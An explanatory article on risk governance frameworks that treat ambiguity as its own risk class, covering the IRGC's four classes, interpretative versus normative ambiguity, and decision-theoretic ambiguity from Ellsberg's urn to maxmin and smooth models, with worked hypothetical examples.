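# Risk governance frameworks that treat ambiguity as a separate class of risk

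## Risk governance and its four classes of risk

Risk governance consists of the institutions and processes through which a society identifies, assesses, judges, manages and communicates risks. Government agencies do much of this work, but companies, scientists, campaign groups and citizens also help decide which risks a society accepts. Some frameworks sort risks by how much people know about them and how far they agree, then prescribe a different kind of management for each class. The most prominent comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation in Lausanne that advises policymakers and regulators. The framework's four classes are simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous risk. Ambiguous risk is the unusual class, covering cases where the data may be good but people still disagree about what they mean or what to do.

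### What the standard formula requires

The usual way to put a number on a risk is to multiply the probability of a harmful event by the damage it would do:

risk = probability × damage

In an invented example, each car on the road has a 1 in 500 chance per year of a serious crash, which does €100,000 of damage. The expected damage is 0.002 × €100,000, or €200 per car per year. A seat belt that cuts the damage by 40 per cent saves €80 a year. If it costs €20 a year, the regulator should require it and does not need to hold a public meeting first.

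That calculation requires crash records good enough to estimate a probability, and agreement that the €100,000 is the right measure of the harm. Suppose the records don't exist, and specialists can only say that the chance of a crash is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50. The belt then saves between 40 cents and €800 a year. Its €20 price falls within that range, so the formula can't show whether the belt is worth buying. The regulator could pick a figure in the middle, but the evidence doesn't favour the middle over either end.

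Now suppose the records are excellent and everyone accepts the 1 in 500, but people disagree about the damage. One group counts repairs and hospital bills and arrives at €10,000 per crash. Another also counts grief and lost years of life and arrives at €1,000,000. For the first group the belt saves €8 a year and is a waste of money; for the second it saves €800 and is a bargain. More crash records will not bring them together, because they already accept the same records. (A third group might say that forcing people to wear belts is itself a harm, and that one has no obvious price in euros at all.)

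IRGC (2017), the revised introduction to the framework, defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity or event for something that humans value. This definition covers risks for which nobody can supply a probability, since a probability is only one way to express uncertainty. It also leaves room for ambiguity, since it doesn't specify which humans or how they value what is at stake.

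### Simple, complex, uncertain, ambiguous

A risk is simple when its causes and size are clear and its handling is uncontroversial. IRGC gives the examples of car and plane accidents, which are addressed by compulsory seat belts and flight recorders. A simple risk can still be large, as the number of people killed by cars shows. A risk can also become simple over time. Seat-belt laws had opponents when legislatures first debated them, some of whom objected on grounds of personal liberty. Ortwin Renn, the German sociologist who led the work on the framework, prefers the word "linear" in a later restatement, *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, because cause leads to effect in a straight line. Simple statistical models are therefore enough to calculate the chance of harm, as with the known health risks of smoking.

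With a complex risk, the causal links are hard to identify and quantify, but expert research can work them out. The standard example is a large electricity grid. A hospital depends on the power network, which depends on its fuel supply, and a failure in one can spread through the others, so an engineer cannot calculate the chance of a blackout from the failure rate of any single part. Renn lists several sources of this difficulty: causes that strengthen or cancel each other, feedback loops, long delays between cause and effect, and differences between individuals. Mixtures of pollutants in city air have most of these. Such risks are classed as complex rather than uncertain because better models eventually produce usable estimates.

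An uncertain risk is one for which the data or the understanding are too weak to support confident estimates of likelihood or damage. IRGC's example is synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems that do not occur in nature. If someone releases a new organism into the open environment before a full assessment of its effects, there is no record of similar releases from which to estimate a probability. Uncertainty can also remain after experts have done their best with a complex problem, if their models still give very wide margins of error. The boundary between complex and uncertain risks is therefore not sharp. It depends on whether expert work can produce confident estimates, and often nobody will know until the experts have tried.

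Uncertainty has parts, too. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, divide it into four components:

- **Variability**: people, animals or ecosystems differ in how they respond to the same exposure, so one figure cannot fit all of them.
- **Measurement error**: instruments, samples and extrapolations (from high doses to low ones, say) give results that are off, either at random or consistently in one direction.
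- **Indeterminacy**: the process itself contains chance, and identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes.
- **Lack of knowledge**: nobody has studied the question, or nobody has thought to ask it.

Whether a regulator should wait for more research depends on which of these components is involved. Better instruments reduce measurement error. More study can map variability between people but can't remove it. Waiting does not reduce indeterminacy. Lack of knowledge is difficult to handle because a regulator cannot easily tell how much is unknown. In *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, Renn similarly advises that where further research can reduce the uncertainty, the risk should again be treated as a complex one for experts to resolve. Where it cannot, he advises managers to take precautions and avoid irreversible effects.

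A risk is ambiguous when people legitimately disagree about what the findings mean (interpretative ambiguity) or about what is tolerable (normative ambiguity). IRGC's main example is the long European dispute over genetically modified crops.

### Mixed risks and the dominant class

Few risks belong to only one class. IRGC describes a combination as the most common case, and recommends that decision-makers use the dominant characteristic to decide how widely to involve other people. In *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, Renn scores a few examples on complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. Passive smoking is low on complexity and uncertainty but high on ambiguity. Nuclear energy is high on complexity and ambiguity, with relatively little uncertainty, and information technology in "smart" cities is high on all three. Renn treats smoking itself as a simple risk. The smoke is much the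 same, but with passive smoking somebody else breathes it in, and people then have to argue about how far one person's habit may burden another.

Renn's rules rank ambiguity above uncertainty and uncertainty above complexity, so the "dominant" characteristic is not necessarily the one with the highest score. A highly ambiguous risk calls for public discussion, however uncertain it is. A highly uncertain risk calls for precaution only if its ambiguity is low, and a complex risk goes to experts only if its ambiguity and uncertainty are both low. Nuclear energy is therefore treated as an ambiguous risk even if its complexity is as great as its ambiguity.

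This relies heavily on scores that are only verbal. "High" and "low" are judgements, so two competent analysts could score the same risk differently and end up with quite different procedures. IRGC's list of governance failures includes both a process that is too inclusive for a trivial risk and one that is not inclusive enough for an ambiguous risk. IRGC also warns that too much inclusion can end in "paralysis by analysis". The right class can also change during a long process, as evidence comes in or a controversy starts.

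### Where the scheme came from

The scheme grew out of environmental policy in Germany. In 1998 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the federal government, published a report that sorted global environmental risks into six types with names from Greek myth. Andreas Klinke and Renn developed the idea in *Prometheus Unbound* (1999), a working paper for a technology-assessment academy in Stuttgart, and then in their 2002 article, whose subtitle lists risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based strategies. Renn then chaired the team of experts that developed IRGC's framework, which was published in full in 2005 as the white paper *Risk Governance: Towards an Integrative Approach*.

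Researchers then tested the framework in case studies of genetically modified organisms, stem cells, nature-based tourism and Europe's gas infrastructure. In 2008 Renn and Katherine Walker published the results in a book that also included criticism from outsiders. Klinke and Renn revised the model in 2012 in response to such criticism. They wanted an institution to treat its first estimate of a risk as provisional, watch what happened after it acted, and correct both the estimate and the measures. They also tied each step to the institution's resources, including money, staff, databases and trust between the parties. An agency with no toxicologists, for example, cannot carry out a sound appraisal. The 2017 edition keeps the four classes and the original sequence of phases, and describes the 2012 model in an appendix.

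By IRGC's own account, public bodies have used the framework, though mostly for background and vocabulary. The US Department of Homeland Security checked the definitions in its 2010 risk lexicon against the white paper. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission included a review of the framework in a 2012 proposal for risk regulation, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged the white paper as a source for their 2016 manual on joint risk analysis. The European Commission drew on it for the risk chapter of its toolkit on better regulation. Two other uses were more substantial. The Health Council of the Netherlands, in a 2006 report on nanotechnology, adopted IRGC's description and judged the framework usable for the risks of that technology. SAFE FOODS, an EU-funded research project, adapted the framework to the needs of the European Food Safety Authority. These uses are weak evidence that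 sorting risks into four classes leads to better decisions, because an agency can borrow a definition of risk without asking whether a given risk is uncertain or ambiguous.

### From pre-assessment to a verdict

Sorting risks into classes is one step in a longer process. In pre-assessment, the participants frame the problem, look for early warnings and set the boundaries of what they will study. Appraisal then combines a technical risk assessment with a concern assessment, in which social scientists study how people perceive the risk and what they fear or value. (IRGC now describes the technical assessment on its website in terms of "plausibility and severity", a looser standard than probability times damage.) During characterisation and evaluation, analysts assign the risk to its class or mixture of classes, and decision-makers judge whether society should bear it. Management means choosing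 measures, carrying them out and monitoring the results. Communication, stakeholder involvement and attention to the social context accompany every phase. At an EU workshop in Brussels, Renn (2011) argued in *Risk Governance* that most risk management consists only of appraisal, management and communication, which leaves out the framing at the start and the explicit judgement in the middle.

That judgement has three possible outcomes. A risk is acceptable if there is no need to reduce it. It is tolerable if its benefits make it worth running, as long as someone takes suitable measures to reduce it. It is intolerable if no such measures could make it worth running, and the only option is then to ban the activity or switch to another with similar benefits. Analysts often draw this as a traffic light, with green, amber and red areas on a chart whose axes are probability and the extent of the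 consequences. These are the two terms of the old formula, but the chart cannot show where one colour should stop and the next begin.

The examples in IRGC show that judging whether a risk is acceptable involves much besides probability. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a number of countries suspended or phased out nuclear power, while others went on planning new plants. As of 2017, France, Germany, Canada and Australia banned gene editing in human embryos, yet in 2016 the British regulator had allowed a London team to edit embryos in the first seven days of their development. IRGC's example of an acceptable risk, meaning one that needs no reduction, is the internet of things (everyday devices with a network connection), because users, on the whole, prefer the convenience. This is a strange choice, since IRGC also mentions connected medical devices and vehicles, and the danger that hackers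 could cause physical accidents.

Public authorities work mostly in the amber area. Private actors can manage acceptable risks, through insurance for instance, and intolerable risks call for a ban or a substitute. In *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, Renn says that if experts cannot agree whether a risk is tolerable, public managers should act to reduce it anyway. He calls drawing the two lines around the amber area one of the most controversial tasks in the process, and describes two ways authorities have done it. For chemical risks, the UK Health and Safety Executive compared one risk with another. The Swiss canton he calls Basle County set up a round table of industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups, with a professional mediator. The members struggled to reach consensus, and did so only by fixing the lines for a limited time, on the understanding that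 the standards would tighten as better ways to reduce the risk became available.

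## Interpretative and normative ambiguity

The members of the Basle round table had to decide how much risk their canton should accept. People can disagree about this even when they agree on what an accident would do, because they value different things. Renn and his colleagues call this normative ambiguity. Interpretative ambiguity is disagreement about whether an effect is harmful, even when everyone accepts the measurements.

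Both definitions date from IRGC's 2005 white paper, which Renn republished as *White Paper on Risk Governance* (2008). He describes ambiguity there as "giving rise to several meaningful and legitimate interpretations" of accepted assessment results.

### Whether an effect is a harm

Renn illustrates interpretative ambiguity with electromagnetic radiation. Suppose researchers expose volunteers to it and find that nerve cells in the brain become more active. Two neurologists look at the same scans and accept the finding. One calls the change an adverse effect because something external has altered how the brain works. The other calls it a bodily response with no bearing on health, like a pupil narrowing in bright light. More scans would not settle their disagreement, because both already accept that the change occurs.

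A shared rule for what "adverse" means might help. If the neurologists agreed that an effect is adverse only when it outlasts the exposure or impairs some function, they could test for that in the laboratory. An interpretative dispute can therefore become a research question again, but only if the parties agree on a definition, which they may not do.

Renn's other examples in the white paper include food supplements, hormone treatment of cattle and low concentrations of substances that damage genes. He says many scientific disputes about risk concern what the results mean for health and the environment, and have little to do with methods or measurements. This is an experienced analyst's impression, and he gives no count to support it.

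### Whether an agreed harm is tolerable

Smoking illustrates normative ambiguity. Klinke and Renn note that the link between smoking and cancer is clear, but people still dispute how far governments should regulate it. Two health ministers could accept the same death toll, agree that every death is a harm, and still disagree about policy. One might want warning labels because adults may take a risk they know about, while the other might want to end sales because addiction leaves smokers with much less choice than the labels assume. Another study of lung cancer would not settle their disagreement.

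Klinke and Renn's other example is pesticide residues in food. Most experts agree that the danger to health is very low, yet many people demand strict rules. This case is harder to classify because people can want the same rule for different reasons. One shopper thinks any trace of a synthetic poison in an apple is contamination, even if it makes no one ill, so she counts as a harm something the experts do not. Another accepts that the residue will almost certainly not harm him, but objects that the grower benefits from the spray while he bears the risk without having been asked. The first shopper's complaint is interpretative and the second's is normative, but both would give the same answer to a poll question about whether they wanted stricter rules.

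Renn's remarks on risk perception in the white paper may partly explain why people feel so strongly. People judge a risk as less serious when they believe they can control it. Most believe they could give up sweets or alcohol if they wanted to, but shoppers have less control over what farmers spray on crops.

The smoking example also shows that a simple and certain risk can still be ambiguous. Complexity and uncertainty concern causes and probabilities, while ambiguity concerns how people judge the results. People can know exactly how many deaths an activity causes and still disagree about how many are too many. Renn accepts that complexity and uncertainty make ambiguity more likely, presumably because gaps in the evidence allow several readings of it, but he also says that quite a few simple and highly probable risks cause controversy.

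The framework's simple class contains risks whose handling is uncontroversial, so strictly speaking a simple risk cannot be highly ambiguous. Renn lists smoking among the simple risks, but only in the sense that its causes are simple. A government proposal to ban cigarettes would be controversial in a way that seat belts are not.

The kind of ambiguity in a dispute affects what an authority can hope to achieve. In slides for an IRGC symposium, Renn (2013) sets the goal for interpretative ambiguity as a common understanding among all stakeholders, and the goal for normative ambiguity as a legitimate procedure for making decisions that bind everyone. The neurologists might come to agree about what the scans mean. The two ministers may already understand each other, in which case a workshop on mutual understanding would not settle their dispute. They need a vote, or some other procedure whose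 result the loser will respect.

### How the definition widened

IRGC and its authors have not always meant the same thing by "ambiguity". In their 2002 article, Klinke and Renn used the word for differing legitimate interpretations of the same data, and for disagreement about how desirable or severe something is. Under the 2005 definition, which is similar, the parties share an assessment result but disagree about what it means or whether the risk is tolerable.

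In the 2017 edition, IRGC traces ambiguity to "divergent perspectives on the risk, including the likelihood and severity of potential adverse outcomes". The original edition included severity but not likelihood, so the revision extends ambiguity to disputes about how likely an outcome is.

Two engineers assessing an old dam might disagree about its chance of failing in a given year, with one estimating 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000. They agree that a failure would drown the village below, and that this would be intolerable if it were at all likely. Under the older definition, the gap between their figures is a sign of uncertainty rather than ambiguity, because the engineers do not share an assessment result. Under the 2017 definition, the risk can count as ambiguous because they have divergent perspectives on the likelihood.

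The label matters in practice because Renn's rules give ambiguity priority over uncertainty. If the dam is classed as an uncertain risk, its managers should take precautions, perhaps by lowering the water level while engineers investigate. If it is classed as highly ambiguous, they should open a public discussion. The villagers are entitled to say how much danger they will accept, but they cannot find out which engineer is right about the concrete.

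The wider definition still has some merit. Two engineers who confidently contradict each other don't fit IRGC's description of uncertainty very well. Experts do sometimes disagree in this way, as the WBGU's did over gene technology. An agency that leaves every dispute about probability to experts may also exclude people whose doubts about the figures deserve an answer.

The broader definition makes the ambiguous class very large, because almost any disputed risk involves someone who doubts the official probability. If such doubt is enough to make a risk ambiguous, the uncertain class includes only risks about which the experts all admit ignorance, and many risks move from precaution to public debate. The narrower definition is more useful for sorting disputes, since it separates disagreements that evidence could end from those it could not.

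Even the white paper does not keep to it consistently. Renn lists low-dose radiation as an example of high interpretative ambiguity. Yet much of the argument about low doses is about whether they cause any cancers at all, which researchers have to extrapolate from the effects of large doses. Renn counts such extrapolation as a source of uncertainty, and his examples of highly uncertain risks include possible effects of pollutants that are too weak to detect statistically. The white paper therefore classed a dispute about likelihood as ambiguity twelve years before IRGC added the word "likelihood" to the definition.

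### Sorting a dispute

Two questions, asked in order, follow from the 2005 definitions:

1. Would the parties still disagree if they accepted the same data? If they would not, the dispute is about evidence, and the risk is complex or uncertain.
2. If they would, would they still disagree once they also accepted the same estimate of harm? If agreeing on the harm would end the dispute, the ambiguity is interpretative. If the dispute would go on, it is normative.

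In the invented seat-belt dispute, both groups accepted the crash records but disagreed on a figure for the damage. Their dispute was interpretative because they would have agreed about the belt if they had agreed on that figure. Someone who thinks it is wrong to force drivers to wear belts would object regardless of the figure, which makes that objection normative.

A dispute usually involves several kinds of ambiguity at once. In IRGC's account of Europe's argument over genetically modified crops, industry has promoted the technology's benefits. Members of the public have feared harmful consequences, doubted that the benefits would last, and distrusted the evidence that companies produced to get their products registered.

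If laboratories with no stake in the outcome repeated the company studies and everyone accepted the results, people who had objected only because they distrusted the companies would have little or no objection left, because their part of the dispute was about evidence. IRGC nevertheless presents the whole controversy as an example of ambiguity, which makes sense under its 2017 definition but less under the older one.

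Suppose everyone accepts data showing that a gene from a crop has spread to wild plants nearby, with no sign that the plants grow or spread differently. A seed company could call this a harmless change, while a conservationist could call it damage to a wild species. If agreeing on how much harm it does would settle their disagreement about the crop, the dispute is interpretative. A farmer who agreed that the harm was small might still refuse the crop because he saw little benefit in it for anyone but the company. His objection is normative, and field trials would not address it.

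EU law seems to allow for objections that remain after a shared assessment. IRGC reports that since 2015, member states have been able to restrict or prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified crops on their own territory, even after the EU has authorised them.

The test can mislead because people may not give their real reasons. Someone with a moral objection to a technology may cite a health study because regulators have to respond to health studies. A company may cite its safety data even though it would sell the seed on any data that met the legal requirements. How the parties respond when the evidence changes is a better guide to their reasons. If a new study answers an objection and the objector immediately raises another, the data were probably not the reason for the objection.

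*Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, a 2014 conference paper by Johansen and Rausand, describes a third kind, linguistic ambiguity, in which a statement has two or more possible readings. This can make people seem to disagree when they hardly do. For example, an engineer who calls a bridge "safe" may mean that its risk is tolerable, while a resident takes the word to mean that the bridge cannot fall down. Clear definitions reduce this ambiguity, so it helps to ask the parties what they mean before asking either of the two questions.

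### When values enter the data

Both questions assume that people can agree on the facts first and bring in their values afterwards. Critics doubt that people can separate facts from values this clearly, because researchers make choices that depend on values before they have any results to interpret.

One such choice is the endpoint, meaning the effect that a study measures. A pesticide trial that counts tumours in rats will miss a decline in bees. Researchers also have to choose the boundaries of the system they study, such as whether to include farm workers as well as consumers. *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science* reviews earlier work on this point, including the argument that all expertise depends on choices that define a system and how people could improve it. The choice of model also affects the results. If one toxicologist assumes that a poison has no effect below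 a certain dose, and another assumes that the harm falls in a straight line to zero, they will estimate different numbers of deaths from the same experiment.

The burden of proof is perhaps the most awkward case for the test. In a hypothetical study, 10 out of 1,000 people who never handled a pesticide develop an illness, compared with 15 out of 1,000 who handled it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, so a scientist who follows the usual convention reports no significant effect. Her colleague thinks manufacturers should have to show that their products are safe, and points out that the same figures are compatible with a doubling of the illness. They accept the same data and would agree about the pesticide if they agreed about the harm, so their dispute counts as interpretative under the test. But they disagree because they make different value judgements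 about whether it is worse to ban a harmless product or to permit a harmful one.

Johansen and Rausand make this complaint in general terms. They find the two kinds of ambiguity vague and closely tied, since one can be a source of the other. They also object that treating ambiguity as a special condition implies that other risks have a single objective description, which many risk researchers deny. Their main criticism is that IRGC looks for ambiguity only in conflicting readings of finished results, and so cannot explain how ambiguity enters an assessment. They propose a category of contextual ambiguity for the differing premises and framings behind an assessment. They would not always try to remove it, because several framings can give a decision-maker a fuller view of the problem.

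Renn and his co-authors do not claim that risk assessments are free of values. In the white paper, Renn calls risks mental constructs and says that complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity describe the state of knowledge about a hazard, not the hazard itself. He also extends ambiguity to disagreements about the assumptions and boundaries that people use to define the possible outcomes, which covers much of what Johansen and Rausand want to add. He places several of the contested choices in pre-assessment, before the studies begin, when participants settle scientific conventions such as how to define the dose at which a substance has no adverse effect.

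IRGC defends separating facts from values mainly as a division of labour. It wants different people to be responsible for appraising a risk and for managing it, because this makes both jobs more objective and the people doing them easier to hold to account. But it wants both groups involved in pre-assessment and in the final judgement, where facts and values are considered together.

This answers the charge of naivety well, but it is less helpful to someone who disagrees with the conventions. Analysts assign a risk to its class after the appraisal, when the endpoint, the model and the standard of proof are already set. The colleague who wanted manufacturers to prove safety may then seem to be rejecting the data.

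## How ambiguity in decision theory differs

In decision theory, a situation is ambiguous when the decision-maker cannot assign a single probability to an outcome. An economist might also call that pesticide study ambiguous in this sense, because its figures are compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the illness. This kind of ambiguity can arise even when everyone agrees about what would count as harm.

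Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead, in *Ambiguity and therapy in risk management*, observe that ambiguity has taken different forms in different disciplines. They use the term for situations with several plausible and possibly contested interpretations, which is close to Renn's usage, while the economists' version began with a bet on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a decision-maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where she does not. The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to make this distinction unnecessary in 1954. He showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if she assigned a probability to every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). These probabilities are degrees of belief, so a person can have one without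 any objective information, for example about whether there is life elsewhere in the universe (Heal and Millner 2017).

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that fit no such probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the player chooses between bets with these payoffs:

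| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Between red and black, most of the people Ellsberg asked chose red. Between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most chose "black or yellow". Each time they took the bet for which they knew the number of winning balls. But suppose an observer tries to work out what probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* such a player gives to the three colours:

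1. She prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, and the prize is the same, so *r* > *b*.
2. She prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
3. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first step.

The contradiction remains whatever number of black balls the player assumes and however much she values $100, since every bet pays either that or nothing. Her choices violate Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle. The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added to both when the ball is yellow, and adding the same amount to both should not change which one she prefers.

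To guard against careless answers, Ellsberg put the bets to economists and statisticians at seminars and let them reconsider. Some, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, at one point including Savage himself, broke the axioms and stood by their choices once they understood the conflict. A few people consistently preferred the unknown mixture, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable.

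Howard Raiffa, who felt guilty about his own violations, replied that a player who prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", should presumably prefer a coin toss between her two favourites to a coin toss between the two bets she rejected. Yet both tosses give her a one-in-two chance of winning, whatever colour the ball is. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. This is a reasonable defence, because the unknown parts of the two rejected bets cancel out when the toss combines them, but a player who holds only one of those bets still faces unknown odds.

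### Rules for a set of probabilities

If no single probability fits the player's choices, a set of probabilities might. In the urn, the probability of red is 1/3, while that of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, proposed that the decision-maker judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set:

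V(*f*) = min over all *P* in *C* of Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Here *f* is an option, *s* is a possible state of the world, and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the value of what the option yields in that state. *P* is one way of assigning probabilities to the states, and *C* is the set of assignments the decision-maker considers possible. For each option, she works out the sum for every *P* in *C* and keeps the lowest result. She then picks the option whose lowest result is highest, which is why the rule is called maxmin expected utility.

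The rule reproduces the usual choices. If the player values money at face value, the bet on red is worth about $33 whatever the mixture, but the bet on black is worth nothing if there are no black balls. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth about $67 whatever the mixture, while the bet on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, two of which are distinctive. Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, the bets on black and on yellow both depend on the unknown proportion, but a coin toss between them has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever that proportion is. Under certainty independence, a person who prefers one option to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same constant prize. The classical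 independence axiom applies this requirement to mixtures with any third option, and Raiffa's argument needs that stronger version.

Choices satisfy these axioms, along with some standard ones, if and only if they follow the maxmin rule for some set *C* and some values *u*. The set is therefore whatever reproduces the person's choices, and it doesn't have to summarize the evidence. A person could have a wide set because they know very little or simply because they are cautious.

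A milder rule, alpha-maxmin, also gives some weight to the best case:

α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule of this kind in 1951. Setting α at 1 gives maxmin. In the urn, a player with α below one half prefers black to red, so the rule can also describe the minority in Ellsberg's example who had that preference. Ellsberg's own rule combined the worst case with a best estimate, and gave the estimate more weight the more confidence the person had in it.

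Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model, introduced in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), uses the whole set of probability assignments instead of its extremes. The decision-maker weights each assignment by how likely she thinks it is to be right. She calculates the expected utility under each, transforms it with a function φ, and averages the results using her weights. If φ is a straight line, she behaves as Savage's theory requires. If φ curves so that bad results count for more, she is averse to ambiguity, and Klibanoff and colleagues treat maxmin as the limiting case of infinite aversion. The weights describe her beliefs and φ describes her attitude to ambiguity, so the model separates ignorance from caution.

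### An illustrative disaster

In a hypothetical example, a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and specialists can say only that its probability is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. A precaution that costs 20 units would prevent it.

At the low end, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1 unit, which is too little to justify the precaution. At the high end it is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 units, which is enough to justify it. The two options break even at 2 per cent, well inside the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts maxmin with a stricter standard, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set, which neither option does here.

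Under maxmin, the decision-maker should take the precaution, because the worst expected loss is 100 without it and 20 with it. Alpha-maxmin gives the same answer as long as α is above about 0.19. In the smooth model, the result depends on the weights. Suppose she puts 90 per cent of the weight on the low probability and 10 per cent on the high one. The average expected loss from doing nothing is then 10.9 units, so someone indifferent to ambiguity would skip the precaution. If she squares the expected losses before averaging them, doing nothing scores about 1,001 against 400 for the precaution, so she takes the precaution.

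Maxmin is very sensitive to whose estimates the regulator includes. If ninety-nine experts put the probability at 0.1 per cent and she also includes one who puts it at 10 per cent, the rule recommends any full precaution that costs less than 100 units. If she leaves that expert out, it recommends spending no more than 1 unit.

Aversion to ambiguity can also weigh against precaution. If the cost of the precaution were unknown, somewhere between 5 and 200 units, its worst case would be twice as bad as that of doing nothing, so doing nothing would be the better choice under maxmin. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (KeAi, 2025) reports that Peixin Liu and co-authors found the same pattern in a climate-economy model. Aversion to ambiguity about the climate's sensitivity, or about economic damage, led to larger cuts in emissions, while aversion to ambiguity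 about the cost of cutting them led to smaller ones.

### Two groups and one probability

All these calculations assume that everyone counts the disaster as a loss. Suppose the disaster is the failure of a sea wall, which would turn farmland into salt marsh. The farmers count this as a loss of 1,000 units. A group of conservationists counts it as a gain of 300, because the land was marsh before anyone farmed it. Both groups put the cost of strengthening the wall at 20 units.

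Once the engineers finish their work, suppose everyone accepts a probability of 5 per cent. The farmers compare an expected loss of 50 with a cost of 20 and want a stronger wall. The conservationists compare an expected gain of 15 with a cost of 20 and want to leave the wall as it is. The set now contains a single probability, so no ambiguity remains in the decision theorist's sense, but the groups disagree as much as before. In IRGC's terms, their disagreement about whether the marsh is a harm is interpretative ambiguity.

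Restoring the original range wouldn't help either, because for the conservationists, strengthening the wall is the worse option at every probability from 0 to 100 per cent. The maxmin formula allows many probabilities but only one set of values, *u*, and this case involves two sets of values.

A theorist could add the second set of values and take the worst case over groups as well as probabilities. With the range restored, the farmers could lose 100 units if nothing is done, while either group would lose 20 if the wall is strengthened, so this rule favors strengthening the wall. But it gives the decision to whichever group says it has the most to lose, and the conservationists may fairly ask who agreed to that. It also requires a common scale for the two groups' gains and losses. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't supply one, because it leaves the zero point and the unit of each person's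 scale arbitrary.

### Probabilities and consequences

Johansen and Rausand compare the rival concepts by the part of a risk assessment each one concerns. An assessment has to cover what can happen, how probable it is and what the consequences would be. Ambiguity in risk governance mostly concerns the consequences, while ambiguity in decision theory concerns events and their probabilities. They also discuss a version from James March, who studied organisations, in which a person's preferences may be vague or unstable, as when a conservationist can't decide whether she wants the marsh back. Johansen and Rausand object that March traces ambiguity to the limits of human judgement rather than to the thing people are judging.

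Johansen and Rausand have two complaints about decision theorists' definitions of ambiguity. The first is that many of them depend on whether anyone can know the true probability, which makes no sense if probabilities are degrees of belief. This doesn't affect Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose set of probabilities comes from a person's choices and requires no true probability. The second is that the definitions are too narrow because they ignore consequences. This includes definitions based on imprecise beliefs, though Johansen and Rausand find those less objectionable.

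They also complain that it is unclear how Ellsberg's ambiguity differs from ordinary uncertainty. For risk governance, this is largely right. Heal and Millner use "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" for the same thing, and IRGC would use "uncertain" for most risks that decision theorists call "ambiguous".

Johansen and Rausand's definition covers both concepts. They call risk information ambiguous when there are several interpretations of its basis, content or implications, whether held by one person or by different people. This includes both rival probabilities and the dispute over the marsh, so a regulator who used the definition would still have to find out which kind of ambiguity she faced.

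### Rival experts

When two experts give different probabilities for the same event, the decision theorist's concept describes the problem better. Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends partly on how unanimous the information is. Each expert may be confident of one figure and so face no ambiguity, but the person who has to act on their advice does face it, and she can include both figures in her set of probabilities. This works less well if one expert's figure is higher only because he thinks engineers should err on the side of safety, since the set then conceals a disagreement about values.

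A policy text that switches between the two meanings can go wrong in either direction. Suppose it defines an ambiguous risk as one with no agreed probability, then prescribes public discussion because people disagree about values. People at a meeting about the illustrative disaster would be no better able than the villagers below the dam to tell which expert is right. They might settle on a probability of 5 per cent as a fair compromise, without any evidence for that number.

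In the opposite case, an analyst reads that the sea wall is an ambiguous risk and applies maxmin. She enters a range of probabilities and a loss of 1,000, and recommends strengthening the wall. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has taken the farmers' side without saying so, and her report leaves out the conservationists' objection.

*Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* describes precaution as a way to prepare for uncertainty and live with it, so it would not answer that objection either.

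The evidence doesn't transfer easily, either. Experiments with urns show that many people dislike unknown probabilities, but because every player wants the $100, they show very little about how people behave when they disagree about what is worth having. Slides from the National Academies in the United States, based on work by Oehmen and Kwakkel, avoid the confusion by plotting the level of uncertainty and the diversity of values on separate axes. On such a chart, the illustrative disaster would be high on uncertainty and low on diversity of values, and the sea wall with its agreed 5 per cent would be the reverse.

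## Other typologies built on agreement over facts and values

Charts like the one from the National Academies, with knowledge on one axis and values on the other, go back at least to 1959, when the organisation theorists James Thompson and Arthur Tuden published a grid that matched decision styles to forms of organisation. Hoppe (2011), in *The social and political construction of public policy problems*, knows of no earlier version, and lists later ones from business management, policy studies and the study of science. He takes this wide use as a sign that the typology is valid in many fields, though it may also have spread because a two-by-two table is easy to draw.

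### Causes and preferences

Thompson and Tuden asked whether decision-makers agree about what causes what, and whether they agree on which outcomes they want.

| | They agree about outcomes | They disagree about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree about causes** | Computation | Compromise |
| **They disagree about causes** | Judgement | Inspiration |

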